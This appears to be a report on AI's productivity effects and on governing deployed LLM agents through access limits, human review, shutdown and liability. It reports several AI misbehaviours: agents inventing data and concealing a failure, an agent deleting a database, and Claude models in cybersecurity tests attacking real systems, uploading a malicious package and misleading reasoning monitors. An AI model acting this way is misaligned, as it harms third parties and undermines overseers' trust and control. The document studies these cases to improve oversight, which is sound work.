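The Copilot users mostly kept doing their own work with some help. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people give AI a larger share of the work. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, such as analyzing stock data, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any software, including AI, while a program recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. The researchers then grouped these actions into steps to see how each person did the task.

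People worked 24.3 percent more efficiently when they used AI to help with steps of their usual method. When they used it to automate the work, their method changed substantially and they became 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the AI's output. Someone who receives a finished report, unlike the person who wrote it, has to trace where each figure came from and may need to redo the analysis to find out whether one is wrong.

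The freelancers changed their own method, but they had no automatic tests, no agreed error rate and no colleague to take the doubtful cases. They were responsible for the whole result and had to check it themselves. This is closer to adding an approval step at the end of a task than to the refund company's spending limit, which lets most cases through without a check. The finding therefore doesn't show that redesign slows people down.

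The numbers are also less precise than they look. The freelancers chose how to use AI, and some may have automated a task because they found it difficult. Only three people did each task, so one slow worker could noticeably change the results.

Wang, Shao and colleagues also gave the 16 tasks to AI agents working alone. The agents were at least 88 percent faster than people and cost at least 90 percent less, but their work was worse. The agents sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result, and one that could not read its files looked for different ones instead of reporting the problem. The researchers therefore suggest giving agents the steps a program can readily do and leaving the rest to people. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better, so the suggested division of labor will probably last longer than the measured difference in quality.

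### The productivity J-curve

If redesign takes time to raise productivity, early studies may find little benefit even when the eventual gain is large. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in a 2021 article, *The Productivity J-Curve*. New technologies like AI require investment in intangible assets, such as new procedures, training and knowledge of what works, which company accounts mostly leave out. The hours employees spend creating these assets count as a cost immediately, but the assets do not count as output.

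Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the process, while the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the ten employees have made something valuable. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 110 units with the new process. Productivity appears to jump by 22 percent, from 0.9 units per employee to 1.1, although it is only 10 percent higher than at the start. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise look roughly like a J.

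Measured productivity understates progress while the company is investing and can overstate it afterwards, when the company benefits from an asset that isn't counted among its inputs. The example assumes that the redesign works, but a failed redesign would produce the same figures in the first year.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on American manufacturers that they had collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run and that gains came later. Factories that used AI bought more industrial robots, cut staff and accumulated more unfinished goods. Some of the early loss could be unrecorded investment, as in the example. But the unfinished goods suggest that production itself was disrupted, perhaps because one step had changed and the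 next had not yet been adjusted to match.

Older businesses suffered most of the losses. They may have had more to replace, as in electrification, though weaker management or outdated equipment could also explain the losses. Companies pursuing growth lost less, possibly because a growing company can use the extra capacity, while one that only wants to cut costs has to shrink something else before it benefits.

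The study is the best evidence that AI can produce a J-curve, but it covers AI used in factories before ChatGPT existed. Installing a system that controls machinery can interrupt production in ways that giving office workers a chatbot does not. The customer support study found no initial dip, and the startups in the 2025 experiment also gained quickly. A temporary loss therefore seems to depend on how much of its existing work a company has to reorganize.

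The J-curve can also become an excuse, because a manager whose AI project is losing money can always claim that the gains are still to come. The company can make that claim testable by stating beforehand what it is investing in, which results should improve first, and by when. A company that has retrained nobody and changed no procedures has built few of the assets that are supposed to produce the later rise.

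### Why many effects are small

Many companies have not begun redesigning work. In November 2026, executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers but that most had not figured out what to do next. Surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it are more positive. In one by Anthropic, 80 percent of organizations said their investments in AI agents were already producing measurable economic returns. Both accounts could be accurate, because a project can repay its cost without noticeably changing a whole company's productivity. McKinsey, whose survey linked profits to redesigned workflows, also sells help with redesign.

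Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 41 percent of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. Dillon and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours. These results suggest that AI had not quickly transformed ordinary jobs. Productivity could still have risen, because employees can produce more in the same hours for the same pay.

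Such small effects have at least three possible explanations, which imply different remedies. If companies have been slow to redesign, better tools alone will not help much. If the tools were too weak, it may have been reasonable for companies to wait. If workers have kept the gains as easier days or time off, the benefits are real but do not appear in the company's results.

Weak tools must be part of the explanation. The Danish follow-up and the Copilot trial both studied early products, and building a process around the agents that invented data in 2025 would have been risky. Better technology can also help without redesign, as it did in breast screening. But tool quality does not explain why some startups did better than others with the same models, or why workers used Copilot much more often at some firms than at others.

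Slow redesign fits those differences better, and it also fits the finding that meetings stayed the same length. The evidence is still indirect because Kim and colleagues changed what founders knew, McElheran and colleagues studied an older kind of AI, and Dillon and colleagues had no redesigned workplaces to compare. A stronger test would be to give several established companies the same tool, help a randomly chosen half redesign one process, and follow both halves long enough to measure results after any initial loss.

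The explanation that workers keep the gains is the hardest to test, because workers have reason to hide them. According to 虎嗅网, one executive in Anthropic's study found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. Only about 1 percent of the uses in the study gave employees more rest, but interviews with managers would tend to miss time that employees conceal. The Copilot trial also gives a small sign that workers keep some of the gains. Workers with Copilot spent about 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, which makes their lives a little easier but adds nothing to their employer's output.

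Employees may also fear the consequences of admitting what AI can do. Two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's study were hiring less because of AI, although only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. An employee who reports that a task now takes an hour instead of a day may receive more work, or see a colleague's job left unfilled. The people who know which steps have become unnecessary therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and the company then lacks the information it needs to redesign the process.

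## Deploying LLM agents: limits, escalation and liability

If a company no longer approves everything its agent does, it needs other ways to prevent mistakes and limit the damage they cause. The refund company from the earlier examples has an outline of a plan, in which the agent pays small refunds, a specialist handles doubtful requests, and an auditor checks a sample every week. The company still has to decide what the agent can access, which cases a person should handle, who can switch the agent off, and who pays for its mistakes.

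Two frameworks, both written largely in Singapore, help with these decisions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. *When Does AI Augment Work?* came out of a 2026 workshop of researchers, companies and regulators. It is much shorter and concentrates on how people and agents divide a workflow.

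### Sorting actions by cost and reversibility

The company can begin by listing each action the agent might take, what a mistake would cost, and whether anyone could undo it. Looking up an order changes nothing. The company can cancel a store credit before the customer spends it, but it may never recover a bank transfer, and it can't take back an email that admits fault for an injury. A thousand wrong $20 refunds cost as much as one of $20,000, so the agent needs a limit on its daily total as well as on each refund.

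IMDA separates the factors that make a mistake more serious, such as access to sensitive data, from those that make it more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. *When Does AI Augment Work?* considers only the stakes, whether someone can correct a mistake before it does serious harm, and whether a qualified person can inspect the output and recognize a failure. IMDA's list does not include how easily a person can inspect the output. This is a significant gap because a company can take back a wrong refund only if somebody finds out that it was wrong.

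Dayos, an AI automation company in IMDA's case studies, had an agent take over its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether the mistake could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

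Dayos says the change saves $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Dayos also treats access requests as fully reversible, which is debatable. If the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person can copy them before anyone notices, and revoking access does not erase the copies.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The agent should have only the tools and data it needs, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. The refund agent needs to read orders and delivery records and make payments up to its limit, but not to see employees' salaries or edit the refund policy. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in the surrounding software instead of in the agent's instructions. An agent can fail to follow its instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a database.

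Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes strict limits on its payroll agent in another of IMDA's case studies. Before the agent starts each month, the human resources director specifies which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer in total. Separate hardware blocks any action outside those limits. Salaries and bank details stay in that hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes, so nobody can trick it into revealing the actual data.

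A company can also be wrong about which limits are in place. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

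In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

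Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew about the open connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It found the fourth, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

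Anthropic at first saw the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack on its own, but it continued in most reruns. A company therefore can't count on an agent to notice that a limit has failed and still obey it.

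A refund agent is much less likely to do this kind of damage. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards it normally ships with them. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, so the practical lesson does not depend on why the models acted as they did.

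The refund company can check the agent's limits by trying to break them. Before launch, a tester could use the agent's credentials to try to pay a refund above the limit, open the salary database and email a stranger. Every attempt should fail. IMDA recommends tests like these. In one of its case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts to test an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. From each account, the testers asked indirect questions about parts of the business that the account was not supposed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. The refund company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the agent or its permissions, because a change can allow an action that was blocked at launch.

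Some agents need access that can do harm, so the company can't cut it off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and where the model also took a series of unauthorized actions. The company can still limit such access. The refund agent has to send email, for example, but the company can restrict it to the address on the customer's order.

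### Which cases a person should check

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It lists payments as irreversible, so a literal reading would require the clerk to approve every refund. But it also gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. The refund company can do the same, keeping prior approval for large bank transfers and anything else it could not recover.

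The company then has to decide how to use its reviewers' remaining time. In an invented example, the agent drafts decisions on 1,000 refund requests and gets 20 wrong, and the company has 50 hours for checking. It can have clerks spend 3 minutes on every case, or have specialists spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 cases that a risk score ranks as most doubtful.

| | Quick check of all 1,000 | Careful check of the riskiest 200 |
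|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total time | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Wrong decisions among the cases checked | 20 | 16 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions found | 12 | about 14 |

The careful check finds about two more mistakes in the same time, and the other 800 customers get their answers immediately. But it does better only if the risk score puts enough of the mistakes in front of the specialists. The careful check wins when:

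share of mistakes in the reviewed group × 90% > 60%

The share therefore has to be more than two-thirds, or at least 14 of the 20 mistakes. If the company picked the 200 cases at random, they would contain about four mistakes, and the specialists would find three or four of them. Without a good risk score, the company would be better off with the quick check.

The result also depends on how accurate the quick check is. If clerks caught 80 percent of mistakes in 3 minutes, the risk score would have to capture 89 percent of all mistakes for the careful check to catch more. If tired clerks caught only 40 percent, 44 percent would be enough. The company can't choose sensibly between the quick and careful checks without measuring how many mistakes its reviewers catch and how many its risk score captures.

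Counting mistakes is also a simplification, because some cost far more than others. The company can ignore the four mistakes outside the reviewed group if they are $20 refunds, but if one is a $5,000 refund, the careful check may cost more overall despite finding more mistakes. A company can avoid this by sending every large refund to a specialist, whatever its risk score.

### The case for approving everything

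The best argument for having a person approve every case is that the company may not know which cases are risky. A risk score based on mistakes that clerks caught will tend to miss the kinds they overlooked. Dishonest customers may also learn which requests skip review and keep theirs just under the limit.

A score is especially unreliable if it depends on the agent's explanation, because the same misunderstanding can produce both a wrong refund and a low score. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the hacking incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because its claims to be in a simulation misled them too. The refund company should therefore base its score on facts that the agent did not write, such as the amount, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims.

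Having a person approve every action avoids this dependence on a score. It suits a new agent's trial period and work where mistakes cause irreversible harm and a person can spot them quickly. But it works only if people keep paying attention, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

IMDA suggests monitoring reviewers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Very fast responses, like the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, are a clear warning. The overruling rate is harder to interpret. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer would reject 2 percent of the agent's decisions, and one who misses 40 percent of the mistakes would reject 1.2 percent. A manager who didn't know how many decisions were wrong couldn't tell whether the 1.2 percent came from a careless reviewer or from a careful one checking a more accurate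 agent.

Planting known mistakes is a better test. If the company mixes 50 deliberately wrong drafts into the queue, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of mistakes should find about 45, and one who catches 60 percent about 30. The company has to make sure it never pays the refunds in these drafts, and reviewers should know that it runs such tests, even if they don't know when.

To test the risk score, auditors have to check some of the cases it ranked as safe. This is slow because mistakes among those cases are rare. The score is no longer good enough if more than a third of the 20 mistakes are among the 800 unreviewed cases, an error rate of about 0.8 percent. If auditors catch 90 percent of the mistakes they look at, they would have to check about 400 of these cases and find no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below that level. At 15 minutes per case, that takes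 100 hours.

Even a good score would probably fail this test. With four mistakes in 800 cases, auditors would on average find about two in a sample of 400, so they would need a larger sample to tell a good score from a bad one. At 40 cases per batch of 1,000, that would take more than ten batches. The company should therefore start with broad approval and narrow it as evidence accumulates, perhaps one type of refund at a time.

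### Exceptions, warnings and the power to stop

The specialist who receives the refund company's doubtful cases needs a substitute when absent. Like AWS, IMDA recommends blocking an action when nobody is available to approve it, and it also recommends blocking actions that no policy covers. Blocking a refund only delays it for the customer. But when an agent handles requests for urgent medical treatment, doing nothing can harm the patient, so unanswered cases should go quickly to another person. Reviewers also need enough time. If the 200 risky refunds arrive every week, checking them takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job.

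In August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software, even though it had warnings, a limit and staff on duty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market, but missed the eighth. Old code on that server could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

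Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the trades piling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already.

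Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance about when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted, so even a short discussion about whether to stop would have been expensive.

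An automatic limit could have stopped the 4 million trades, which nobody could have approved one by one. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), already required brokers to set limits on their financial exposure in advance and reject orders that would exceed them. It also requires brokers to review their controls every year and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply.

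Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. Knight's reviews had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The certificate was in effect another approval step, signed by someone who lacked the information to refuse. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

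The case is therefore good evidence for automatic limits but much weaker evidence for executive certification. Certification makes a senior person responsible, which may encourage better reviews, but the person signing needs test results and not just assurances. Trading losses are also unusually easy to limit because a computer can add them up, whereas a company couldn't detect that its agent is giving customers bad medical advice by calculating a simple total.

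For the refund company, payments could stop automatically once the day's total reaches twice the usual amount. A manager on duty should be able to switch off the agent at any time without asking permission, under written conditions that favor stopping too early over stopping too late. The company should also practice switching it off. A shutdown may leave some refunds half finished, so staff have to know which customers have already received their money and be able to handle the queue themselves until the agent is running again.

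### Keeping people able to review

People may lose the skills they need to review or replace an agent if it does most of the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors detected precancerous growths less often after the clinics had started using it than before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. The result is still concerning because the doctors were experienced in the task.

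The two Singapore frameworks treat this risk differently. IMDA discusses it mainly as a training issue. It warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn, and that employees may no longer know how to do critical work when an agent fails. It recommends that organizations identify each job's core skills and give people enough practice to keep them.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* argues that sign-off rules and audit trails give people control only if reviewers have the skill to use them, and that a redesigned workflow may gradually erode that skill. The tasks easiest to hand to an agent are frequent, follow clear procedures and are easy to check, but junior staff also develop judgment by doing them. Oversight could therefore go from good to poor over five years, even if nobody changed the rules.

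*When Does AI Augment Work?* proposes that each organization keep a record of its workflow. The record would cover what the agent may do, where people can overrule it, serious errors, the total time spent on checking and repairs, and the effects on employees' skills and careers. IMDA gives much more detailed advice about permissions, testing and monitoring. The two are complementary, but neither offers much evidence that its recommendations work. IMDA relies largely on companies' accounts of their own systems, and the paper illustrates its approach with a proposed survey project that nobody had yet tested.

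The refund company could give each clerk 20 requests a week to decide without seeing the agent's draft. This keeps the clerks in practice and lets new ones learn on simple cases. The company can also compare their decisions with the agent's to measure the agent's errors independently, since a clerk who has seen the draft may be influenced by it. Deciding these requests takes time that the agent was supposed to save, so the company should include that time when calculating the savings.

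### Who pays when an agent errs

The company that uses the agent usually has to deal with the customer's loss first, as Air Canada did. It may recover some of the money from the developer, depending on their contract. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $150,000 after a faulty software update, and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $20,000. The company would bear at least $130,000 of the loss, even if the developer was entirely at fault.

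Different companies may supply the language model, the agent and the payment tool. IMDA advises companies to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider using an agent if the gaps are too large. The contract should also specify who tests the access limits. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with its partner, and has since set requirements for partners before they run such tests.

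The company can't count on the developer to accept liability the way Digital Diagnostics does for its eye exam, so it should keep its most important limits under its own control. The market access rule, for example, requires brokers to have direct and exclusive control of their financial limits. They may hand certain other controls to a customer that is also a registered broker, but they remain responsible for the whole system.

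Insurance may cover some of the losses an agent causes, but companies shouldn't assume that their existing policies do. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so it might not pay for mistaken refunds. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has also introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, effective January 2026. Cyber insurance may cover an attack on the agent but not a mistake the agent makes within its permissions. Before launch, the company should describe the agent to its insurer and get a written answer about whether its policies cover both attacks and mistakes. Enforced limits on the agent and good records may make insurance easier to get, since they let the insurer estimate the largest likely claim.

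In the European Union, the AI Act will add oversight duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not for a shop's refund agent. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety laws, the new date is August 2, 2028.

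The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensating people who suffer harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), provides for compensation by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive covers psychological harm, and Inside Privacy notes that it now covers AI and other software. Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, according to Reed Smith, and failing to provide security updates can count as a defect.

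The directive would rarely help with a wrong refund, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If a defective agent controlling a family's heating let the pipes freeze and flood the house, the family could claim against the agent's manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, such as those based on contract or fault, so a customer who loses only money may still have a case against the company that used the agent.

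The new rules are due to apply to products that come onto the market from December 9, 2026, a date the EU clarified in a correction, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter a great deal for agents, because developers often replace the model inside them. EU countries must also write the directive into national law by the same date, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many were making little progress.
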